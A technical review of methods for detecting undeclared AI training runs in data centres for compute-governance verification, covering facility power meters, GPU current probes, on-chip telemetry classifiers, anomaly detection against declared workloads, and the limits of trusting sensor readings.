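*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives some idea of how a lower band works on real electrical recordings. It tested a band of 0.08 to 0.5 Hz on 100-second stretches of data and one of 0.016 to 0.3 Hz on 500-second stretches. The study added power logs from real training jobs, scaled to a cluster of 16 H100s, to background recordings made in three seasons by three meters at the California Institute of Technology. The fine-tuning job's power swung by about 2.4 kW, while the meters measured between about 250 kW and 5.5 MW of apparent power (voltage multiplied by current).

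Detection depended heavily on how the cluster drew its power. Commercial supplies usually have three wires, each carrying its own phase of the current. When the cluster drew from only one, the detector could compare that phase with the other two. Using the lower band, it then found both language-model jobs in every hour at every meter. Using the upper band, it failed only on the fine-tuning job at the largest meter. The 13.4-second job's step frequency is just below the upper band, but the detector still found the job at every meter by picking up its harmonics.

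When the cluster drew evenly from all three phases, the campus's ordinary load usually masked the cycle. The 13.4-second job was still visible in the lower band at the smallest meter in every hour in winter and summer, but in only 3% of hours in March. Masking is less of a concern at a large AI data centre, where a training run could make up most of the load. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the main run accounts for 90% of the AI work's peak power.

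The false alarms are more worrying. The study set each threshold using a week of recordings without the job, aiming for one false alarm a day, or about 14 over the two-week test. The typical single-phase test came close to that target. In three of the 18 combinations of meter, season and band, the number of false alarms was 7 to 13 times the target, reaching 178 in the worst case. The campus load had changed since the study set the threshold. Setting thresholds with more recent data didn't reliably help, since older thresholds did better about as often as they did worse.

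Kimpson and colleagues set their 1% false-alarm rate on simulated traces whose general character never changes. They recommend that a verifier calibrate the detector on a facility's own recordings from periods known to contain no training, or on artificial traces generated from each recording. The campus results suggest that this calibration might not stay valid for long.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

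A line in the spectrum is evidence of a regular cycle, but workloads other than training can have one too. Servers that only process prompts may repeat the same heavy calculation under steady demand, and so may servers that work through a large batch of questions offline, for instance to evaluate a model. Both are inference, but Kimpson and colleagues expect that either could produce a cycle similar to that of training.

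Three more elaborate classifiers, two of which combined the tracker's score with other measures of regularity, separated simulated training from ordinary simulated inference perfectly. But they also labelled five kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97% of traces. These included a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and gradient calculations without weight updates.

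If two jobs produce the same power trace, no software can tell them apart from the trace alone. A spectral line in the trace therefore gives a verifier reason to ask the operator what was running, but doesn't prove that it was training.

The hardware can add lines of its own. Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on an A100. The card's power-management system caused the line, which appeared only when the load was changing. In a large cluster, the lines from cards with independent controllers should mostly cancel out, but those from other equipment may not. Gravitational-wave researchers keep catalogues of the lines their instruments produce, and a verifier could do the same for each facility.

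The detector in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* learns which frequencies are always active at a site and excludes them. In March, it excluded 63% of the lower band at the smallest meter, compared with 18% in winter, and so missed the 13.4-second job for most of the month. Excluding known frequencies can therefore also remove the evidence of training.

A facility may also have permission to fine-tune models or to train below a threshold. The detector would find those jobs too, so the verifier would need a separate estimate of their size, such as the uncertain one based on energy use.

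### Training without a common step

The method relies on the chips working in step. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an asynchronous run, whose steps drifted out of time. The three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. The classifier that scored 100% used the shape of the power trace, so other features may still reveal training when its rhythm is irregular. They tested only this one simulated form of asynchronous training.

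Some distributed training methods, such as DiLoCo, are only partly asynchronous. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the other groups only occasionally, but the chips within a group still take their steps together. A meter covering several groups might therefore record several weaker lines instead of one strong one. Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognise, because much of it runs as inference.

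### The shortage of measured data

Kimpson and colleagues call synthetic data their study's primary limitation. They based the simulated training on published measurements. Their inference model follows how serving software schedules work, but they chose the size of its fluctuations themselves and didn't check them against real traces. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, so it is less certain than the detection rate.

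On a busy A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the power by only a few watts, because a single card has no other chips to wait for. A test on one GPU therefore wouldn't provide the missing evidence. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record a multi-GPU training run with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

The campus study is closer to a real test because it used real background recordings. But it added the training signals to them afterwards, using readings from the GPUs' own software that were averaged over a second. One of the jobs was more regular than the simulated runs. Its fine-tuning steps took between 10.1 and 10.3 seconds, whereas Kimpson and colleagues assume a variation of about 10%. If large runs are that steady, their lines will be easier to find than the simulation suggests.

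Grid engineers have the same shortage of data. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres and similar loads behave electrically, and sorted the evidence by type of model and type of behaviour. Of the 33 combinations with any evidence, 25 had none from electrical measurements. New connection rules may lead to more measurements. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, now limits the variation in a large site's power to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz, assessed in steps of 0.1 Hz. Checking compliance would require a spectrum of the site's power over most of the range in which training lines should appear.

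## Telling training from inference on a single GPU

A sensor on a single GPU can pick up differences within one training step, whereas a meter on a whole facility can detect training only if thousands of chips change their power draw together. Two studies from 2026 trained classifiers, programs that sort recordings into categories, on measurements from real GPUs. Both classifiers recognised training with 97% to 98% accuracy, but neither study tested a job on more than one server.

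### What happens inside a training step

Training and inference both run the forward pass, so processing a user's prompt involves much the same matrix multiplications as the first part of a training step. Only training then runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and updates the weights.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. But a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed, so a server that reads prompts at three times the token rate of training could draw the same power. Arithmetic per byte of memory traffic doesn't separate the two well either. On an H100, it was in the same range as training for 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tried.

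Changes in power over time are more useful. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) logged GPU power ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs that served models to simulated users. In fine-tuning, each forward pass produced a short period of high power, and each backward pass a longer and more variable one. In serving, power was briefly high while the model processed the prompts, then lower for a longer period while it generated its replies.

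Serving can also produce a regular power cycle. In some of the tests by Wang and colleagues, a fixed number of requests was always in progress and the replies were of similar length. The requests finished at about the same time and new ones replaced them together, so the power rose and fell regularly.

The weight update has no counterpart in inference. Most developers use adaptive optimisers, algorithms that keep running averages of each weight's past gradients and use them to decide how far to adjust it. This takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and write several numbers for every weight. According to *NOVAK* (2026), a paper on one such algorithm, standard software goes through these numbers several times per update, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs.

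A model with 8 billion parameters on an H200 shows the difference in scale. Suppose the software makes only one pass. For each weight, the chip reads the weight, its gradient and two running averages, then writes back all but the gradient. At two bytes per number:

Memory traffic: 8 × 10^9 weights × 7 numbers × 2 bytes = 112 gigabytes

Time at the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second: 23 milliseconds

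The arithmetic is perhaps a dozen operations per weight, which would take about 1 millisecond even at a tenth of the chip's BF16 peak. The matrix-multiplication circuits are almost idle for the other 22 milliseconds, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. The forward and backward passes for a batch of 4,096 tokens would take at least 200 milliseconds.

### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this dip from outside the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field around a cable, onto the supply cables of one H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. The coil responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, so a dip in these recordings is a moment when the current fluctuates less strongly.

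The study's 930 traces each last five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ten times each in four modes:

- inference
- full fine-tuning, which updates every weight
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights
- gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update.

The other 250 traces cover 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data and an idle GPU.

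Software calculated 30 features from each trace, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly the current repeats. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so the classifier can't distinguish kinds of job simply by how much current they draw.

The classifier is a pair of random forests. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. Each forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, and each tree sorts a trace with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than half of the signal is below 2 kilohertz (kHz). A single tree easily fits the quirks of the examples it is trained on. A forest reduces this problem by combining the votes of trees trained on different random samples of the examples, with a random choice of features at each test.

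A forest classifier can still learn to recognise particular language models instead of training in general. If recordings of the same model appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, the result would overstate how well it works on models it has never encountered. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore split the models into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group.

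The classifier was 97% accurate on these held-out models, compared with 55% for labelling every trace as training. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on macro-averaged F1, a stricter measure that gives equal weight to training, inference and non-AI work and penalises both missed traces and wrong labels.

Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies. In inference and every phase of training, less than 1.5% of the signal's power was above 20 kHz, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. At two bytes per reading, that would cut one GPU's data from 1.7 terabytes a day to under 7 gigabytes.

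They also built a test for the dip itself:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current)

"Current" here means the strength of the current's fluctuations. This strength is fairly even during the forward and backward passes, so a trace without an update has a depth near zero. The test checks frequency as well as depth, because an idle moment can also produce a deep dip. The remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise in an idle moment but mostly below 10 kHz during an update. Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold so that the test added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings of inference and non-AI work.

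The classifier detected between 48% and 100% of traces from training disguised in ways absent from its own training data. With the dip test added, it detected at least 98%.

The study's inference recordings consist of repeated forward passes over 512-token sequences. They include no text generation, which is most of what a chatbot does. The comparison is fair in one respect, because each model used the same batch size in training and inference and only the task differed. But the recordings don't show how often the classifier would misclassify ordinary serving as training.

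In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson repeated the analysis on the same traces with fewer features and a lower sampling rate, and got 91% accuracy. He then tried the classifier on his own recordings of a much smaller model on the same type of GPU. It flagged all of the ordinary training as training, along with 2.4% of the prompt processing and none of the text generation. A second version, whose examples also included disguised training, flagged all of the prompt processing as training.

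The high accuracy on held-out models did not predict this failure, because that test only measures how well a classifier handles new models. A verifier also needs to test it on the permitted work that a real data centre runs. This difficulty is one argument for methods that need no examples of training.

### Nine on-chip readings from nine types of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide. Once a second, they recorded processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amount of data sent and received over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. Reading these values doesn't slow the job down or reveal the model's weights or data.

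The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

Their software cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features from each, such as how memory use changed over time and whether power draw followed a regular cycle. They used two random forests, one to identify AI work and one to identify training. The second left out absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed so that it wouldn't just learn patterns specific to particular chips or models.

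The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Accuracy was nearly the same with five-second windows. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8%, which suggests combinations of features matter more than any single one.

These figures are for runs the classifier hadn't seen, but it had usually seen other runs of the same programs. In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary program at a time and trained the classifier on the rest. Its average accuracy on the missing program was 97.6%, so it was doing more than recognising programs it had already seen. When training was disguised in ways the classifier hadn't seen, its average detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%.

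All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the software could forge them. A meter outside the chip could replace at least the power reading. When Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's readings with those from a smart plug, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that the chip reported during ordinary work. The plug couldn't replace the readings of memory use or clock speed.

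### Carrying a classifier over to other GPUs

A verifier can't collect thousands of examples on every new chip, so a classifier needs to work on types of GPU it wasn't trained on. The same job can produce quite different patterns of power draw on different chips. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) describes the power draw of A100s and H100s training the same weather model. The A100s' power fluctuated widely and regularly fell back to a baseline, while the H100s' stayed within a narrower range without these drops.

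Rahman and Tajdari's classifier remained accurate despite such differences when its training data covered many types of chip. They trained it on eight of the nine types and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each type in turn. Accuracy was 100% on eight types and more than 99% on the B200.

Classifiers were less accurate when their training examples came from only one type of GPU. Those trained on one data-centre GPU were still more than 90% accurate on the others, but those trained on a consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore do better to collect examples from several types of data-centre GPU than many from one.

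The near-perfect results on unseen GPU types are also higher than the 98.2% from the main test, although workloads on a new chip should be harder to classify. This is probably because the training data included many of the same programs running on the other eight types. The test therefore shows that new hardware alone doesn't make the classifier unreliable. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would work on new hardware running new programs, which a verifier would face when a data centre installs its next generation of chips.

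Gargiulo and Kulp used a single card, so nobody yet knows how well a current-probe classifier transfers to other cards. Neither study tested the power smoothing built into the GB200, which could weaken the patterns that both classifiers rely on.

### When training is rare

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's training flags were correct. That figure depends on how common training was in the test. Combined with the detection and false-alarm rates, it implies that just over half of the test windows were training. In a data centre that mostly serves models, a much smaller share of the flags would be correct.

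Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 runs, of which 1% are training, and the same error rates apply to each run:

Training runs flagged: 100 × 98.9% = 99

Other runs flagged: 9,900 × 3.06% = 303

Share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 303) = 25%

About three-quarters of the flags would be false, even though the classifier is right about 97% of the runs. The rarer training is, the worse this gets:

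| Share of runs that are training | Correct flags per 10,000 runs | False flags per 10,000 runs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the classifier flags a run, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers. If 1% of runs are training, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

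Under continuous monitoring, a GPU that serves a model all day produces 2,880 half-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would mean about 88 false flags per GPU per day. The verifier could combine the scores of many windows before raising an alarm, as Kimpson and colleagues do with their facility meter. That works if errors occur at random, but they may not. In Kimpson's test of the second current-probe classifier, all the errors occurred during prompt processing. A server that only processed prompts would trigger an alarm in every window, so combining windows would not help.

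The 3.06% false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of work in the study, so the rate in a real data centre could be higher or lower. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test serving many users at once, which is probably the most common permitted work in a large AI data centre.

### Speed, richness and coverage

| | Current probe | On-chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | About 10 million | 1 |
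| What it records | Changes in supply current | Nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use |
| Length of recording | 5 seconds | 30 seconds in the main test |
| GPU types tested | 1 | 9 |
| What each GPU needs | A probe on its supply cable | Software to collect the readings |
| Source | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |

The probe is fast enough to record a single weight update. On-chip telemetry read once a second would nearly always miss a 23-millisecond dip, so that classifier has to rely on slower patterns across several readings. Wang and colleagues warn that the sensors on the A100 and H100 don't show changes faster than about a tenth of a second, so reading them more often would help only up to a point.

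On-chip telemetry is much easier to collect from every GPU in a data centre than probe readings are. A verifier who used probes might fit them to only a random sample of GPUs, which could be enough because large training runs use many chips. If a run occupied a tenth of the GPUs, and its chips were effectively a random selection, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 probes was on a GPU in the run. The other probes would also give false alarms, so one flag among the 50 would not be strong evidence of a training run.

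The two signals could be used together. The two accuracy figures don't show which signal is better, because the studies used different programs, definitions of inference and tests. Nobody has published results for both methods on the same jobs.

### From one chip to a large cluster

Neither study went beyond a single server. Gargiulo and Kulp trained each model on one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's runs included 224 that spread ordinary training over several GPUs, but never more than eight. A frontier training run divides the work among thousands of chips, and each chip spends part of every step waiting for the others.

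This waiting should make the training cycle easier to see in power measurements. The cycle was barely visible in the power draw of the single A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, but when Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on several servers, the power fluctuated in a pattern matching the alternating periods of calculation and communication.

But the weight update could become much harder to detect. Developers often divide the update among the chips so that each adjusts only its share of the weights. If 16,384 H100s shared the update of a 405-billion-parameter model equally, each would adjust about 25 million weights. By the same calculation as before, with the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, this would take about 0.1 milliseconds instead of 23. A test that averages the current over 20 milliseconds would almost certainly miss it. A longer pause for communication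 might come just before or after the update, but chips also communicate during inference when a large model runs on several of them.

Rahman and Tajdari expect training on many GPUs to be easier to recognise because the chips exchange data. Their nine readings cover PCIe traffic but not traffic over NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs in most of the data-centre servers they used. The classifier could therefore detect much of this exchange only through its effects on other readings, such as power and utilisation.

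Longer steps would also require longer recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training trace contained at least one complete update, and shortened the steps of three models to fit into five seconds. Llama 3's steps took more than six seconds, so about a fifth of five-second recordings from one of its GPUs would contain no update. DeepSeek-V3's steps took nearly 20 seconds, so about three-quarters would contain none. A verifier could solve this by recording for a minute, but would still need to train the classifier on examples from real clusters.

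## Checking a GPU against recordings of its declared work

A classifier that recognises training needs examples that resemble whatever training the operator might run. A verifier could avoid needing these examples by learning only what the permitted work looks like and flagging anything that departs from it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and called the recorded pattern of a job its signature.

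The operator would first run its usual permitted jobs, such as serving its most popular models, while an inspector read the code to confirm that nothing else was running. Meanwhile, sensors would record the chips' power draw or network traffic as a reference. After that, the inspector would need only the sensors. The inspector would ask to see the code again if the readings moved away from the reference recordings or if the operator changed its common jobs.

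The recordings come from the same chips and software that the verifier will monitor, whereas a classifier built elsewhere might encounter unfamiliar models, software or even chip designs. Scher and Thiergart also expect the readings to depend little on what a model is asked. Questions about sport should produce much the same readings as questions about cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless data while the inspector is present.

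They left open which chip activity to measure, whether a job's signature stays the same over time, how finely to define a job, and how often inspectors should investigate a mismatch. For example, they didn't know whether serving Llama 3 70B on 16 H100s would match a recording of the same model served on 128.

In a variant from Baker and colleagues, the verifier runs and records the declared jobs on its own chips, in a cluster that it has physically secured. An hour counts as accounted for if the operator's chips match one of these recordings and the verifier has separately checked that the declared job is genuine. The operator doesn't need to have an inspector in its data centre, but recordings made on one set of chips must be valid for another. The recordings could also mislead the verifier if the chip maker had built a hidden function into its hardware.

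### How an isolation forest finds unusual work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a test of this approach with a sensor outside the chip. Its author, Kimpson, found no earlier test of this kind. He clamped a current probe to the supply cable of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second, a fiftieth of Gargiulo and Kulp's rate. The declared work was serving one language model, which included reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle between requests. The other recordings were of training and non-AI programs.

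Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features from each. Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest as a one-class model, using only windows of declared work.

An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate one data point from the rest. Each tree splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, then splits each part the same way until most points are alone. An unusual point usually ends up alone after a few splits. The method is common for sensor data, and *Detecting the Unexpected* (2026) applies it to readings from a bridge.

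*Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (Ulrich, Krňávek and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with 12 points in two groups of six. The first random split separated the groups. In one group, the first feature was 90 or 95 for five points and 105 for the sixth. The next split happened to fall at 103, so the sixth point was isolated after two splits. A more typical point in the same group took five splits to isolate.

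The forest averages the number of splits over many trees and converts it into a score:

score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate a window, and c is the average for random data of the same size, which is about 10.2 with Kimpson's settings. A higher score means a more unusual window. A window that takes 10 splits scores about 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71.

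The method may miss a job unlike any in the recordings, because each tree makes all its splits without seeing the new job. Ulrich and colleagues tested a tree on a new point that matched one group on the first feature and the other group on the second, a combination found nowhere in the data. The tree still took five splits to place it, as many as for an ordinary point. Averaging over 500 trees, as Kimpson did, makes such a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

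### Results on one H200

Kimpson fitted the forest to just under an hour of declared work. He then set the threshold at 0.629, so that 5% of windows scored above it in another half hour of recordings, which came from a different day and were split equally between text generation and idling. The monitor scored a new window every second and, to limit false alarms, raised an alarm only when three of the last five were above the threshold.

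The forest flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson embedded 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds for those that began when no alarm was active. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

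The data used to fit the forest contained no examples of training, but Kimpson adapted the 25 features from a set that Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen to separate training from inference, so the design did rely on knowledge of training. A verifier looking for another kind of undeclared work might not have such a good set to start from.

For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled examples from the same GPU. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in about half an hour of text generation, compared with none for the forest. That test was too short to rank the two. They differ more clearly in what triggers an alarm, which is training for the classifier and undeclared work for the one-class monitor. During almost an hour of undeclared non-AI programs, the classifier raised no alarms, while the one-class monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

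### How steady and how distinctive the recordings were

The pattern for text generation changed little over five days. Kimpson recorded it in five runs on four of those days, and the forest flagged only 5 of 850 windows. These were the first window of each run, so the GPU may look different as a job starts. The idle pattern varied more. The forest flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% on the next day, the day used to set the threshold.

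Part of that may be because the digitiser had no filter to remove very fast fluctuations, which can show up in the data as slower ones. This had little effect on recordings of training, but an idle GPU draws so little current that the false signal could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one.

A reference recording needs to cover several days. When Kimpson used ten windows from a few minutes of a single run as the reference, the test flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same run. This smaller test used a different flagging rule, so its rates aren't comparable with the main results. But if one card's recordings can differ this much between days, a recording made on the verifier's own chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, might not match those from the operator's chips. Energy per operation varied little between A100s, but a signature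 contains much more detail than this single measure.

The forest separated declared work from training and non-AI work by a thin margin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while the others scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first windows of text-generation runs. The training window closest to permitted work scored 0.658. By the formula above, it took fewer splits to isolate than a window exactly at the threshold would, but the average difference was less than one split.

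The threshold is uncertain because it rests on only two recordings. Resampling them gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641. Every training window was above that range, but a threshold near the bottom of it would have flagged more declared work.

### When a declared job is missing from the recordings

Honest inspectors could fail to record some of the declared work. Suppose an operator declares that its GPUs read prompts, generate text and sit idle, but the inspectors record only text generation. When Kimpson fitted the forest and set the threshold on text generation alone, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle and flagged every window of prompt reading. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspectors can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

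The same mistake has a much worse result if the inspectors fit the forest to text generation, then set the threshold on a later recording that also includes idle time. The forest was fitted without idle windows, so it gives them high scores. If half the windows are idle and the rule allows only 5% of all windows above the threshold, the threshold has to rise above nearly all the idle scores. In Kimpson's test it rose to 0.786, which was also above nearly all the training scores, so the check would miss nearly all the training.

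| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Embedded training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt reading, idle | Text generation, idle | 0.629 | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 0.569 | Monitor already in alarm at the start of 164 | Almost constant while idle |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | None |

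In the last case, the monitor missed every episode of training and raised no alarm on declared work, which Kimpson calls a silent failure. It raised slightly fewer false alarms than the monitor that worked, so false alarms alone would not have revealed the problem. The high threshold also stopped the monitor from flagging prompt reading, which hid the other gap in the recordings.

Inspectors can expose such a failure by running a known training job as a control and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of windows from ordinary training and the silent one flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have revealed the problem. The verifier therefore does need some examples of training, but only to test the monitor.

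Passing this test doesn't prove that a monitor would detect all training. Ordinary training is fairly easy to tell apart from serving a model, so a monitor whose threshold is somewhat too high could still flag it. Kimpson recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as possible. Inspectors should also test the monitor on permitted jobs kept out of the recordings, since a working monitor should flag those too.

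The check can also fail without any sign of it if the recording itself contains undeclared training, so inspectors must be certain what the chip is running while they record it. Kimpson compares this to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors may check warheads against a template taken from a reference warhead, and the hard part is showing that the reference warhead is genuine.

### From one GPU to ten thousand

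One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable on a single GPU. If each GPU in a cluster of 10,000 raised false alarms independently at that rate, the daily total would be

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000

No inspectorate could investigate that many. Even with probes on a sample of 50 GPUs, there would be about 136 a day.

But a single event gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one every two weeks to one every hour and a half. For 10,000 GPUs, that would be between about 700 and 150,000 false alarms a day.

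The GPU was also idle for most of the 8.8 hours. Text generation took up only 0.475 hours, during which the monitor raised no alarms, and there was no prompt reading. Kimpson calculates that the true rate of false alarms during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The rate is therefore almost unknown for busy GPUs, which a verifier would care about most.

With more recordings, a verifier could find out fairly quickly whether the false-alarm rate is low enough. Suppose it could tolerate one false alarm per GPU per year, or about 27 a day on 10,000 GPUs. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, it would need about three GPU-years of declared work without an alarm, which 100 GPUs could provide in 11 days.

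The verifier could also look for alarms that coincide. On the idle H200, the monitor was in alarm at most about 0.1% of the time, even at the top of Kimpson's 95% range. If 10,000 GPUs behaved the same way, at most about 10 would be in alarm by chance at any moment. A training run on 1,000 GPUs should set off alarms on all of them together. A verifier concerned only with large runs could therefore ignore isolated alarms, provided it had probes on enough GPUs and their false alarms were independent.

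False alarms may not be independent of one another. A software update could change the current on every GPU in a cluster at the same time and set off thousands of them. This would be worrying at first but easy to resolve, because the inspectors would need only one explanation.

### What an alarm should lead to

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike the recordings. A higher score doesn't make training a more likely explanation, because training and non-AI programs scored in the same range. The forest also flagged every window of a run that calculated updates to the model and then discarded them, so an alarm doesn't prove that the operator trained anything. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

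Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with such ambiguous findings could first ask the operator for clarification, then check the suspicious chips more intensively. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive access, such as reading the code directly. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, which would be very expensive for an honest operator. If false alarms were frequent, even the mildest of these steps would be impractical.

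Flagging everything unfamiliar also depends on having a short list of permitted work. Security researchers have long struggled to detect network intruders by looking for unusual behaviour, because ordinary behaviour is so varied. Kimpson argues that an agreement could avoid this problem by requiring operators to declare every job, so that any undeclared job would count as an anomaly. That seems workable for a data centre that serves a few large models, but it would be a heavy burden for a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like.

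### Updates, new models and larger systems

Recordings go out of date when the operator's work changes. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors would need access to the code again after every major change. A new model would clearly count as one, but it is unknown whether a new version of the serving software or a different number format would, because Kimpson tested only one model over a few days. The operator could give notice of an update and let inspectors record it on a few GPUs before deploying it to the rest. With Baker and colleagues' variant, the verifier could record the update on its own chips without a visit.

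The recordings are unlikely to take too much chip time. Kimpson used about an hour and a half of recordings for one model. An operator with 20 models, each in two number formats and on three sizes of cluster, would have 120 combinations to record, which would take about 170 hours at the same rate. Inspectors' time would probably matter more, because they would have to confirm what was running in every recording, return on several days and repeat some of the work after each major update.

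A longer list of declared jobs could also weaken the check. Each new recording adds to what the forest classifies as normal, and the margin between declared work and training was already small with one model. Kimpson didn't test the method with longer lists.

His model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as Llama 3 70B, and it fitted easily on one GPU. A large model runs across several GPUs, and a busy server mixes prompt reading and text generation in proportions that change from minute to minute. That could make the permitted pattern much broader than the one in these recordings.

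Frontier training steps can also last longer than the five-second window, and Kimpson excluded windows without a complete step from his detection rates. The check might still work on part of a step, because it tests for departures from the declared work rather than for a particular phase of training. Testing this would require recordings from a cluster that both trains and serves a large model.

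## Trusting the sensor and protecting the operator's secrets

A power reading is useful only if the verifier can trust it, but an operator won't accept a sensor that gives away models or customers' data. These requirements conflict because the verifier wants detailed recordings from a device that the operator can't open, and the operator has reason to fear that such a device, placed next to its chips, could be used to spy on them.

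### Readings from the chip itself

The easiest readings to obtain come from the chip's own sensors. Any program can read them through NVIDIA's management library, NVML, and Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier from these readings alone. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the machine can reset, forge or suppress them. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity.

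Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who is checking whom. A cloud company that monitors a customer can believe them because it usually controls the operating system, but a regulator that monitors the cloud company can't because it lacks that control.

Even untampered power readings can miss short events. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that NVML's power reading is an average over one second, so sampling it 20 times a second doesn't reveal anything shorter. Other researchers put the limit at about a tenth of a second, and the difference may depend on the GPU model. The 2026 study instead used the chip's running total of energy, which gives the energy used between two moments but not how power varied between them.

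Rahman and Tajdari list what a regulator would need before it could trust a chip's readings:

- a path from the sensor to the monitoring software that the operator can't alter
- a signature on the readings, made with a key built into the hardware, which shows that they are genuine and current
- a secure start-up process, which confirms that nobody has changed the monitoring software.

Readings with these protections are called "attested", and no AI chip can produce such readings yet. The H100 has a confidential-computing mode, which shields a job's data from the rest of the machine. But Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke its protections at low cost, and NVIDIA says the mode doesn't cover advanced physical attacks.

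Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips will soon be secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Better security can slow a chip down or delay its release, which gives chip makers a reason to prioritise it less. Flaws in the circuits usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between rival states, the verifier might also distrust the company that designed the chips.

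### Timing a GPU's answers

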